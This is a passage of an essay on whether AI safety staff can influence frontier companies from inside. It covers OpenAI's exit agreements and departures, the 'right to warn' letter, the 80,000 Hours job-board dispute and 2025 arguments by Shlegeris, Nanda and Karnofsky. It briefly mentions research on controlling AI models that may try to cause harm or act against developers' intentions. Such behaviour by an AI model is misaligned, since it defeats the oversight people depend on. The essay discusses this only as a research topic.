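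Four days later, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on part of this. Business Insider reports that Altman had signed one dated April 2023, and Gizmodo reports that other senior executives had also signed documents that put departing employees' equity at risk. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Soon afterwards, OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

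These agreements weakened the threat to resign. A resignation worries an executive more if colleagues, journalists and regulators will hear the reason for it. Under the old terms, a safety researcher who left in protest would usually look like anyone else changing jobs, unless they were willing to lose a large amount of money.

The policy change was also OpenAI's most visible concession to its critics in this period. It came after at least one departing employee had refused to sign the terms and a journalist had published them. OpenAI may already have been revising the papers, as Altman said, but it made its public promises only after the story appeared. This fits what responsible-AI staff had told Rakova and colleagues about pressure from the press.

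### The "right to warn" letter

In the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to make it safer for staff to raise concerns. Of the 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

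The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems but had only weak duties to tell governments. Employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, they said, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they focused on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet covered by any law.

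The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not ban criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

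The last of these went furthest. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first, but only once an adequate one existed. They wanted conditions that would make staff objections count for more, and did not ask any company to delay a model or spend more on safety. This suggests that they found the existing channels inadequate, though the letter does not show that every signatory had tried those channels and failed. Neel Nanda signed under his own name while still working at Google DeepMind.

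### Kokotajlo's reasons and his count

Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 hoping that it would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI. He told Vox that he quit because he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. This doesn't mean he had no influence, since he could have had some and still found it insufficient.

He said more about influence in an August 2024 interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He thought the others had left without coordinating, "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He said that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what researchers could publish. He couldn't see what happened privately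 between Altman and the board, and he couldn't speak for everyone who had left.

Kokotajlo also described a plan from 2022 that had partly worked. Staff at OpenAI and elsewhere would measure long-term risks, get companies to make voluntary commitments about dangerous capabilities, and use those commitments as a model for legislation. OpenAI adopted such commitments but then opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated the most powerful models. Kokotajlo called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan. The episode suggests that staff can help persuade a company to adopt voluntary commitments, which it can later change, and still fail to persuade it to accept binding law.

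Yet he did not regret taking the job. He thought he had learned a lot and "probably made a positive difference", but wished he had left sooner. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

His count is the best figure available, but it comes from one former employee and depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. It also does not include each person's reason for leaving. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, resigned in February and answered "no comment" when asked why. OpenAI fired two others, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April for allegedly leaking confidential information. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, left to direct research at an institute on law and AI.

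John Schulman, a co-founder who had seemed likely to take over the alignment work after Leike, left in August for Anthropic, where Leike had also gone. According to Meyer, Schulman wanted to focus more on safe AI. That could mean he lacked influence at OpenAI, or that he preferred the work at Anthropic. Either way, he and Leike both chose to keep working at a frontier AI company.

### Brundage and Ngo

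Miles Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He had advised its executives and board on how prepared the company was for AGI. His reasons, given in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, differ considerably from Leike's. He wanted more freedom to publish, because OpenAI's limits had "become too much" for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable. He also wanted to be independent, since outsiders rightly question policy ideas from people with a financial interest in the industry. Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do.

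Brundage credited his teams with starting OpenAI's programme in which outside experts attack its models to find flaws, and with driving its first several system cards, the documents that describe a model's risks and tests. Both changed how OpenAI released models. But he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI. He had told the executives and the board about the gaps he saw, and did not say how many they had closed. He still thought most people who got the chance should work at OpenAI, especially on safety and security.

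Meyer speculates that Brundage may also have lost influence. Over the years OpenAI had given parts of his policy work to newly hired senior staff, and his economics team was about to move under the company's new chief economist. Brundage did not give this as a reason for leaving. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work, which suggests that they parted on fairly good terms. It split the rest of his AGI Readiness team among other groups. Some of the team's projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded as well, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

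Richard Ngo, a governance researcher at OpenAI since 2021, left three weeks after Brundage. He told colleagues that his decision had "no single main driver", Data Center Dynamics reports. Unanswered questions about the previous year had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He had also gradually realised that contributing to making AGI "go well" was much harder than contributing to building it, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. This second reason is a milder version of Leike's complaint.

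### What the departures can show

Critics of the 80,000 Hours job board soon cited these events in arguing that it should not list OpenAI's vacancies. The events are evidence about how much staff can influence a company from inside, but nearly all the detailed testimony comes from people who left. Staff who found the company responsive would have had less reason to leave or talk to a journalist. Slightly more than half of the AGI safety staff had stayed, by Kokotajlo's count. Most of OpenAI's employees seemed content after Altman's return, and its jobs were still in demand, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

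The silence of those who stayed is hard to interpret. Some may have been winning arguments that nobody outside heard about, while others may have needed the salary or hoped that things would improve. Kokotajlo warned that colleagues and financial incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company, so even sincere satisfaction among staff is weak evidence that they had influence. The record also understates criticism from those who left, because until May 2024 the exit agreements discouraged the most critical of them from speaking at all.

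Failures are also easier to see than successes. Journalists write about it when a public promise goes unmet and a team leader resigns, but probably nobody outside the company finds out when a researcher persuades a manager to run one more test before a launch, and nobody has counted such cases. The strongest evidence concerns the Superalignment team's computing power, because OpenAI had published its promise and several people independently described the shortfall. The best-documented successes are the system cards and outside testing that Brundage described, but he was describing his own teams' work, and OpenAI might have adopted similar practices without those teams.

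## The dispute over OpenAI listings on the 80,000 Hours job board, and what changed afterwards

People were complaining about the 80,000 Hours job board a year before the OpenAI departures of May 2024. In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, who was worried about the race between AI companies, emailed the charity's staff to object that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under the heading of AI safety. Some had no obvious connection to safety, including IT support and full-stack software engineering at OpenAI, and a product manager and a "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic. Ellen also objected that applicants got no warning about how either company had behaved, while 80,000 Hours described the jobs in the board's tagline as "handpicked" to help them tackle the world's most pressing problems.

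Ellen described what happened next in a comment on Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024). Staff removed one listing and pointed him to their published articles. He told them what he thought the articles left out, and they stopped replying, except to say they might write more about the trade-offs. After he published his complaint in February 2024, 80,000 Hours removed the prompt-engineering job and restored some links to its review of these careers, which it had accidentally deleted from the board a few weeks earlier. It kept listing other non-safety jobs, a decision the review's author defended.

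80,000 Hours did not change the policy itself until around June 2024, after the news about the Superalignment team. It then dropped the OpenAI jobs that were only loosely related to safety.

### Raemon's case for delisting

Raymond Arnold, whose username is Raemon, published his post on 3 July 2024. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He asked 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop advertising any job at OpenAI. He singled out 80,000 Hours because its board seemed to be the most common way people in the movement found such jobs.

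Much of his evidence was already public: the broken promise of computing power, the exit agreements, and the statements by Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. He had also heard privately from former employees who doubted that OpenAI's safety culture was on track to handle AGI. He also cited Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman. She had said that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given its members false information about the company's safety processes.

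Raemon concluded that OpenAI's structure and culture gave people inside little chance of improving things, but he still thought some individuals might do useful work there. They would need an explicit plan for dealing with the organisation, and the ability to work well with its leaders without losing their own moral judgement. They would also need to tell research that helps safety in particular from research that is mostly near-term capabilities work. He thought very few people could do all this. In the comments he guessed that working there was worth discussing only for people at about the 99.5th percentile of effective altruists, and he expected such people to know former OpenAI staff already and not need a job advert.

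In terms of the formula for expected influence, Raemon was saying that *H* (the chance of being heard) and *C* (the effect once heard) vary enormously between recruits. A job board can't select for either, so advertising a job publicly could be a mistake even if an exceptional recruit might be right to take it. The 99.5% figure is only a guess, and Raemon said it was hard to give details because they involved judgements about individuals.

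The commenter JackM replied that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, and that it was better for them to go to people who cared about safety. Raemon expected the average recruit to do slight harm, though the effect would be close to zero because someone else would otherwise have taken the job. He thought OpenAI was good at hiring competent people and steering them into capabilities work, so anyone who got an offer was probably a little better at that work than the runner-up.

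Raemon wanted to leave OpenAI a way back onto the job board, but found it hard to describe one. He wanted the company to make sacrifices that it would be very unlikely to make if it were only exploiting people's goodwill. Promises would not be enough, since he thought OpenAI had already broken several. A new safety team or a commitment to take part in evaluations wouldn't reassure him much either, because the company could do the minimum needed to look good. He would reconsider if Altman left, though he called that a non-starter. He would also reconsider if senior leaders, such as Greg Brockman, or new members of OpenAI's board admitted what the company had done wrong, held Altman accountable, and showed that they took existential risk seriously enough to say what would change their plans for building larger models.

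Nobody in the discussion seems to have expected delisting to put pressure on OpenAI. Ben Millwood, another commenter, doubted that anyone important at the company would be troubled by it. Raemon agreed, and was more concerned about what the listings led people in the movement to believe about OpenAI.

### Barnes's reply

Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. But he held to the charity's position that listing a job doesn't endorse the employer, and said some of the jobs on the board were at organisations whose mission he disagreed with. By then, 80,000 Hours listed only information security and direct safety work at OpenAI, a small share of the company's vacancies.

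Barnes defended the security jobs, arguing that even a reckless company would want to stop its models leaking to competitors, and that the world was better off if they didn't leak. Raemon weakly disagreed but thought the position reasonable, and did not pursue the disagreement. Barnes also thought the other safety jobs were worth doing, even if their staff "lack political power" and "play second fiddle to capabilities work".

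With that concession, Barnes defended the listings on the basis of direct work and gave up any claim that the recruits would change OpenAI's decisions. If he was right, much of Raemon's evidence was irrelevant to his argument. Leike's inability to get computing power from executives shows that he lacked influence, but a researcher without influence can still publish a technique that other companies use.

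Direct work still depends partly on influence, however. A commenter called Rebecca pointed out that technical researchers can't do their jobs, or build much career capital, without resources from the company. They may end up learning to build alliances instead. The Superalignment team was short of computing power and needed some influence just to do its research. Security staff probably depend less on influence, because the company wants their work for its own reasons.

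Raemon asked Barnes what evidence would persuade him to stop listing a safety job. Barnes said he already left out some OpenAI jobs that sounded safety-related, because he wasn't confident that they were. He judged the rest mostly by team. He was keen for people to join Alignment Science, which worked on getting AI systems to follow human intent, and Preparedness, which tracked catastrophic risks. He was less sure about Safety Systems, where he saw more danger of safety work blending into product work. He gave two general tests for dropping a team:

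- The team publishes no relevant safety research within about a year.
- OpenAI rewrites the team's stated goal so that it has less of a safety focus.

He added that he would also change his mind about Alignment Science if its published research didn't match its description.

These are fairly sensible tests of direct work, and outsiders can check them. But a good team could fail the first test through no fault of its own. A team that tests models for dangerous capabilities may do most of its useful work in private, and both Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage later complained about OpenAI's limits on publishing. Neither test covers whether executives act on what a team finds. Barnes also didn't name anything OpenAI could do as a company that would lead him to remove all its jobs.

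### Whether a listing is an endorsement

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that many readers would take a listing as an endorsement of the employer, whatever the FAQ said, because 80,000 Hours' brand is about careers that do good and it more or less does endorse many of the organisations on the board. He also thought that joining an organisation to help it succeed was a very different experience from taking a useful job at one you distrust. He suggested splitting the board in two, preferably on separate websites. One part would contain only organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse, and the other would contain every job that might do good.

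In response to a similar complaint, Jeff Kaufman said that the board endorses jobs, and that the right person can do a lot of good at a very harmful organisation. He thought even "endorses" was a bit strong, and that a job should qualify if it might be among the best opportunities for the right person, given some plausible set of values and beliefs about the world.

Kaufman's distinction is sound, but it doesn't show what readers believe when they see a listing. Cotton-Barratt said he would think better of the existing approach if a survey found that fewer than about 10% of the board's visitors saw a listing as a kind of endorsement. Kaufman said he would also favour splitting the board if many visitors turned out to be newcomers who ignored disclaimers and assumed that anyone taking a listed job would do a lot of good.

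Nobody in the discussion produced such a survey. The closest was an informal Twitter poll from before September 2023, in which 55% of 140 respondents said they hadn't known that the board mixed high-impact jobs with jobs meant to build career capital, and that they thought this mattered. People who answer a Twitter poll aren't a fair sample of the board's visitors, and the poll had no question about endorsing employers. Still, the result suggests that many readers didn't know what was in the FAQ. The person who publicised the poll wrote in September 2023 that changes to the board had mostly resolved the problem, but wrote in August 2026 that the board was misleading again.

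### Who needs a job board to find OpenAI

A commenter called Elizabeth questioned whether anyone who could do valuable safety work at OpenAI needed 80,000 Hours to tell them about it. OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, and she thought someone who discovered its vacancies only through the board was unlikely to contribute much to safety. In her view, the listing would mainly affect people who were undecided about applying, by signalling that 80,000 Hours approved. She made an exception for information security, because a skilled security engineer might never have considered working at OpenAI.

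Kaufman largely conceded this. He saw little harm in listing the safety jobs, but he wasn't convinced that seeing them on the board would improve anyone's plans, and he had no objection to dropping them.

Elizabeth's argument is good, but it also implies that the listings matter less. If nearly everyone suited to these jobs already knows about them, listing them makes little difference to how many good researchers OpenAI hires. The listings matter most for undecided applicants, whom 80,000 Hours could help with a better warning or by removing the jobs. A job board can still be useful to someone who has known about the company for years, because they can learn about a specific vacancy there at the right moment.

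### Whether to trust OpenAI's job descriptions

Barnes said his view depended partly on not expecting OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be "straightforward lies". Raemon thought this far too trusting after the promise of computing power. He gave a 60% chance that one advertised job, for an Alignment Science researcher, was a capabilities job with "token lip service to alignment". In the advert, OpenAI mentioned designing new ways to use language models in alignment research, but also asked for people who wanted to push the frontier of what those models could do.

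Raemon also argued that the job could be a bad one even if OpenAI was not lying. Practising on current models might prepare its researchers for more dangerous ones, or they might sincerely believe this and be wrong. Or the company might be calling ordinary product work "alignment" because it sounds good. An outsider would have trouble telling these cases apart, and he thought 80,000 Hours had a duty to form its own view before recommending the job.

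Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* also discussed what happens to people after they're hired. One said they would be shocked if OpenAI pushed people who took the Alignment Science job into capabilities research against their will. Another had heard that staff were under a lot of pressure to make their safety work useful for products. A third expected people to drift into capabilities work gradually, because the boundary between the two is often unclear and employees have many reasons to agree with their boss in marginal cases. This commenter had a friend who thought carefully while at OpenAI about whether the work was good and decided it was, but a few months after leaving was aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed.

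All of this is anecdotal. One sceptic, who had put the chance that OpenAI had any genuine safety job at roughly zero, also narrowed that view during the dispute. Someone had replied that recent OpenAI papers, including one on supervising models on tasks that are hard for people to check, were obviously attempts at safety research, and that people who joined to do such work had mostly been able to do it. The sceptic then admitted to having conflated producing safety research that others can use with making OpenAI's own products safer. Their revised view was that OpenAI would not slow down much for safety, but might still fund useful research and would adopt the results if doing so took few resources.

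That revised view is quite close to Barnes's. The remaining disagreement was about how good the research is and how much it speeds up capabilities, and an applicant can't learn either from a job description. Published papers are better evidence, which counts in favour of Barnes's first test.

### The tobacco comparison

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, drafted his own text for OpenAI's job card, the board's short entry on each employer. He compared working at OpenAI to working at a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing its harm or using its expertise to develop less harmful products. He blamed OpenAI for substantial harm, acknowledged that it had several safety teams, listed former employees' complaints, and advised against nearly every job there outside safety and computer security.

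Habryka offered the comparison as a way to list the jobs honestly, not as an argument for delisting them. He wanted 80,000 Hours to recommend whichever jobs it thought best, and to be willing to tell people that an employer might threaten them or make them miserable. He compared its role to that of a rating agency, which is useless if it can't give bad ratings. He also had doubts about the safety jobs themselves, because of OpenAI's exit agreements.

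Cotton-Barratt largely accepted the idea of a rating agency and was willing to keep the tobacco comparison, but he would have dropped the flat claim that OpenAI causes substantial harm. In his version, many thoughtful people disagreed about whether to pause AI or speed it up, 80,000 Hours thought both were probably mistakes, and it was therefore "not obviously good to help OpenAI with its mission". He wanted to avoid overconfidence and thought public criticism should be courteous. Habryka disagreed with this version but called it defensible. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that it would apply equally well to Anthropic.

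The analogy shows how a job can be useful at an employer that does harm overall, but it describes the harm less well. Tobacco has already killed enormous numbers of people, whereas the catastrophes that worry AI safety staff hadn't happened, and people who had studied the question disagreed about how likely they were. An AI safety technique can also spread to every other company. A commenter on LessWrong compared the job to environmental management at an oil company. Cleaning up local pollution is good in itself, but it also improves the company's reputation and may weaken the case for regulating it. Safety research could help an AI company in the same way, which is a problem the tobacco analogy leaves out. Another commenter accepted the reasoning but thought it left both cases unclear, because the good still has to be weighed against the harm.

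### How the job card changed

80,000 Hours kept the listings and rewrote the card, twice within five weeks and again before March 2026.

| Date | Advice about OpenAI's jobs | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 July 2024 | None | OpenAI is "currently the subject of news stories relating to their safety work" |
| 5 July 2024 | "We recommend specific positions"; not necessarily other jobs | Link to "considerations around working at a leading AI company" |
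| 8 August 2024 | "We post specific opportunities"; not necessarily other positions | Link to "concerns about doing harm"; note about "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices" |
| March 2026 | "do not recommend almost any roles" | "concerns about OpenAI's track record on safety and responsible development" |

Barnes said that he had put up the first version while the news was breaking and then neglected to update it. A commenter, Peter Barnett, complained that the phrase "news stories relating to their safety work" gave far too positive an impression of an exodus of safety staff, and suggested a replacement. The text of 5 July followed his suggestion closely, but left out his specific warning about jobs that increase AI capabilities. It also dropped the mention of news stories. For about a month, the card gave clearer advice about which jobs to consider, but did not itself indicate that anything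 had gone wrong at OpenAI.

The August version was better. 80,000 Hours replaced "recommend" with "post", which fits Barnes's claim that a listing isn't an endorsement. It also changed "considerations" to "concerns about doing harm", including for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Raemon had suggested telling applicants to judge for themselves whether each job did more good than harm, but 80,000 Hours didn't adopt that. Barnes kept the text short so people would notice it and follow the links.

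Linda Linsefors wrote on 24 July that she couldn't see a disclaimer, and that one should be obvious to anyone skimming the page. She had told LessWrong readers that she was considering a boycott of 80,000 Hours until it added warning labels, and would encourage others who organise AI safety groups to do the same. Neel Nanda welcomed the August text but thought its link about HR practices led to the wrong story. The linked article was about clauses that stopped staff talking to regulators, but he would first warn a friend about OpenAI's threats to vested equity.

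Barnes attributed the August changes to the comments and to discussions among his colleagues. Public criticism had led to new wording on the card within two days, while Ellen's private emails had led to the removal of a single job.

### The rewritten review

80,000 Hours published its new review of careers at frontier AI companies in August 2024. It explained on the EA Forum that it had decided on the update in May, before Raemon's post, because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about working at these companies. Its overall verdict was still "it's complicated".

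The most relevant change was to the list of advantages, which in 2023 had included the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards. The 2024 list had high pay and prestige instead, alongside reducing risk and building career capital. 80,000 Hours now advised that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. The 2023 version had already doubted that most employees could affect many specific decisions, so the charity had stopped advertising a benefit it never had much confidence in, more than it had changed its mind.

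It was also pessimistic about protest, saying that complaining internally, blowing the whistle or resigning would in many cases "probably" make no difference, and could backfire. Its one example of influence was between companies. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy seemed to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. That's a reason to care how the most careful company behaves, but it doesn't show that an ordinary employee can change a company.

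80,000 Hours moved the risk of contributing to dangerous AI to the top of its list of drawbacks, as Barnett had asked in July. It also made its advice on non-safety work stricter, recommending that readers avoid most of these jobs, from building larger models to sales and operations, unless they felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good. It didn't rule out taking a slightly harmful job to build career capital, but it was wary of this argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions.

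80,000 Hours also considered replaceability, which the earlier review had left out. It gave little weight to the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway. A company usually makes an offer to the person it expects to do the job best, and high salaries suggested that these companies were short of talent, so an extra recruit probably increases the amount of work that gets done. By the same logic, a good safety researcher adds to direct work. This reasoning gives much weaker support to taking a job for influence, because the best engineer isn't necessarily the person most likely to change an executive's mind.

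The charity had once described OpenAI as "reasonably inclined towards safety". It now listed reasons for concern, including Altman's apparent willingness during the board crisis to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission wouldn't have bound them. It told readers to look for costly signs of a company's intentions, such as large expenditures, and to discount public statements. It still thought it much better to work for a company that acknowledged the risks than for one that didn't, such as Meta. It cited AI Lab Watch, a site that scores companies on safety and at the time ranked OpenAI second to Anthropic.

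### The board since October 2024

On 21 October 2024 someone asked on LessWrong what OpenAI would have to do, that it hadn't already done, for 80,000 Hours to stop advertising its vacancies. The questioner called the question sarcastic but genuine, and couldn't find the answer in either of the July discussions. The complaint was fair, because Barnes's tests applied to teams, so OpenAI could behave very badly as a company and stay on the board as long as one team kept publishing safety research. This follows from listing jobs for their direct work. If the research is good for the world, the employer's misconduct matters only when it spoils the research, harms the recruit, or makes the company's other work more dangerous.

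In a later forum exchange, Barnes said 80,000 Hours would not post a job it considered harmful overall in the hope that a reader would do less damage than the next candidate. He thought that "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It also wouldn't post a job that a person would have to do badly in order to do good. He did expect the board's users to do more good than the average recruit because they would know more about the risks, whereas Raemon had assumed nearly the opposite about them.

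80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping the world navigate the arrival of AGI, which it thought frontier companies might plausibly build by 2030. In July 2026 it decided to also stop posting experienced roles in some other causes. By then, according to 80,000 Hours, about 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI since the 2025 change. The 2026 announcement set no new rule for frontier companies, but experienced readers are probably more likely to come across jobs at those companies now that the board lists fewer alternatives.

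Over the same period the warnings became much stronger. By March 2026, 80,000 Hours stated on its OpenAI card that it recommended almost none of the company's jobs. It made an exception for safety and security work because OpenAI might create AGI within a decade, which could make that work extremely important. It also invited anyone with an offer to ask for career advice. The card was now closer to Habryka's draft than to anything 80,000 Hours had published in 2024, though unlike the draft it did not mention tobacco.

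By November 2026, the warnings were no longer only about OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' card for Anthropic, *Anthropic*, said that frontier companies in general were speeding towards AI that improves itself, and called this "gambling with our future". It advised readers to take a safety job at one of these companies only if they had a confident case for its effect on safety, compared with their other options, and had tested that case on other people. In 2024 the charity had told readers that the jobs it selected might be "high impact", but now it left applicants to make the case themselves. This is closer to Raemon's view that these jobs suit only people with unusual skill and knowledge, though 80,000 Hours still advertises them to everyone.

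OpenAI was still on the board that month. The 80,000 Hours list of organisations showed 28 open roles at OpenAI, 28 at Google DeepMind and 39 at Anthropic, all marked as safety, policy and security only. Ellen had counted 33 at Anthropic in July 2024. The list described all three companies in the same words, as a frontier AI company "with teams working on alignment, policy, and security". A reader has to open a company's card to learn that 80,000 Hours has serious concerns about it, so Linsefors's point about people who skim still applies.

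Warnings on 80,000 Hours' own cards can't help people who find a job elsewhere. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board*, for example, takes most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and another careers charity, Probably Good. In 2026 it carried an advert for an OpenAI researcher in Alignment Science, the job Raemon and Barnes had argued about two years earlier, and listed "Direct high impact on an important cause" as one of the benefits. The advert may not have come from 80,000 Hours.

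### A new message for people already inside

In 2026 the charity also began advising people who had already taken these jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page of advice accompanying a video about OpenAI, tells employees of frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It claims there are dozens of examples of current and former employees using this leverage, and gives three from OpenAI.

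This is in tension with the 2024 advice but doesn't contradict it. Someone deciding whether to join has to weigh the downsides, including any help they would give to capabilities work. For a current employee, some of those downsides have already occurred, so they may as well use whatever influence they have. However, the page is also meant for people who expect to join a frontier company soon, and the promise of influence could easily become a reason for them to accept a job.

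Two of the three examples are about people who left. Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. Both examples are good evidence that a job at OpenAI can build career capital, but neither involved influencing the company from inside. In the third example, current employees raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities, in public and in private, and 80,000 Hours credits them with "prompting meaningful clarifications and commitments" from the company.

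## The arguments of 2025: narrower defences and stronger objections

80,000 Hours rewrote its advice in August 2024 and stopped listing influence over a company as an advantage of working there. People who defended safety jobs in 2025 also mostly made narrower claims. They wrote about small groups getting companies to adopt precautions that needed few resources, or about research that other companies could copy. Hardly anyone suggested that a new recruit could stop a release. Many of OpenAI's safety staff had left by then, and some critics now argued that nobody should take these jobs.

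### A few worried people at an unwilling company

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to use AI models safely even if the models are trying to cause harm. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagined a company that sometimes talks about AI risk but won't spend much on it. Ten of its employees seriously worry that its models will act against their developers' intentions. They have little political capital, and their best hope is that the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Anything they introduce has to be cheap and make almost no work for other teams, or the company will undo it. Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially.

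Most of this is direct work. The ten staff build the precautions themselves, so they don't have to change the chief executive's mind. They need influence only in the weak sense that nobody stops them. Shlegeris didn't work at a frontier company, but he had a professional interest in the question, since Redwood's research is useful only if someone inside a company adopts it.

Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* doubted that the ten would get even the 3% of the company's computing power that Shlegeris sometimes imagined. One pointed out that ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would be 1%. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, suggested a lower share, perhaps 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other teams' work. Another thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then failed to deliver.

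Shah thought a small team could do useful research with 0.3%. His main objection was that almost every useful precaution makes somebody's work harder. He expected ten randomly chosen safety researchers to achieve little, though a well-chosen ten might do more. A defender of the essay agreed that some of the ten would need hustle and political skill, which are unusual among people who work on AI safety. This concession weakens the argument, which had seemed attractive partly because the staff would need so little skill at persuasion.

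Other commenters described how a company could shut the group out. It might restrict information between teams, move its most important project to a small trusted circle, or decide that people who worry about misaligned AI cause trouble and stop hiring them.

Shlegeris said he usually advised people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, which already had many people who would try to put reasonable precautions in place, so one more would add much less.

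### Nanda on how influence works at Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda, who signed the "right to warn" letter in 2024, leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models. In 80,000 Hours' *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (2025), he said that someone whom key decision-makers trust can have a lot of impact. He thought people earn that trust by being competent and neutral, and by dismissing exaggerated dangers as readily as they raise real ones. He gave his manager, Shah, as an example.

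But Nanda said that only a few senior people working on safety at Google DeepMind deal with the rest of the company. The vast majority support them with research, finished code and evidence that a technique works. He thought that joining a frontier company merely because one cares about safety was probably better than nothing, but that people could do much better with a plan. For most recruits, then, his case rests on direct work that a few influential colleagues can use. He was describing his own employer and managers, which is a reason for some caution.

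Nanda also gave a reason to think that safety staff change outcomes. In his view, many useful things had no opponents but would happen very late or never unless the safety team did them, because everyone else was busy with other problems. He had once assumed that someone at the company would already be working on any profitable idea and that nobody would allow an unprofitable one, but he came to think this was badly wrong. His view bears on *C* in the formula for expected influence, the difference a person makes once heard. But it is one insider's general impression, and he didn't document a decision that the company would otherwise have made differently.

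Nanda was more specific about safety frameworks. When Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results set off an early warning about the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The company had already said it would have protections in place at a certain threshold, so colleagues became much more interested in developing them. Nanda said such rules create "managed crises". If he is right, staff who help write a framework can make it easier for their colleagues to get attention for safety work later.

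The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked Nanda about the view of Beth Barnes, who founded METR. She thought many technical people had joined these companies hoping to influence management, but spent most of their time on research and often lacked the skills to build support for a decision. Nanda saw some truth in this. According to Wiblin, Shah similarly said that his team's main difficulty had shifted from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful things adopted inside a complicated organisation.

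Nanda wanted every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, but he told 80,000 Hours that only certain people would achieve much at a company less interested in safety. They would need to be good at navigating organisations and spotting opportunities, comfortable working with people they disagreed with on important questions, and able to think independently. Nanda said he found it hard to keep a perspective very different from that of the people around him, and that anyone no better at this than he was probably shouldn't join such a company.

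### Karnofsky's case for joining the most careful company

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. He advises the company on how to prepare for risks from advanced AI, and much of his work is on revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, so his own job depends heavily on influence. But in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, published in October 2025, he defended working at Anthropic mainly by describing how the company could affect the rest of the industry.

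He described three routes. Anthropic could make safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. It could attract staff and customers by being responsible, so that competitors had to become more responsible too. And it could study its own powerful models and tell the world what it found. He thought a company needed to be at the frontier to do these things well.

An employee can contribute to all three through direct work. Karnofsky thinks safety is already Anthropic's top priority, so his case depends on his being right about the company's leaders rather than on recruits changing their minds. He is not a neutral judge, because his family has a stake in Anthropic that Wiblin put at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky said, "I don't think people should trust me in general," and didn't expect anyone to take his word that he had never cared much about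 money.

Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president also affected his choice, in a way that doesn't apply to most readers. People who work at a nonprofit benefit from being seen as independent. Karnofsky thought nobody would see him that way wherever he worked, so he gave up less by joining the company.

To support his view that companies will accept cheap precautions, Karnofsky described campaigns against factory farming that Open Philanthropy had funded while he was there. Campaigners asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, and sometimes ten protesters were enough to get a pledge. He thought companies had kept perhaps half the pledges, maybe more. This is reasonable evidence that companies give way when a request costs them little. But the pressure came from outside, so the campaigns don't show that employees are the best people to apply it. Insiders may be better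 at working out which precautions would be cheap, a task Karnofsky also considered important.

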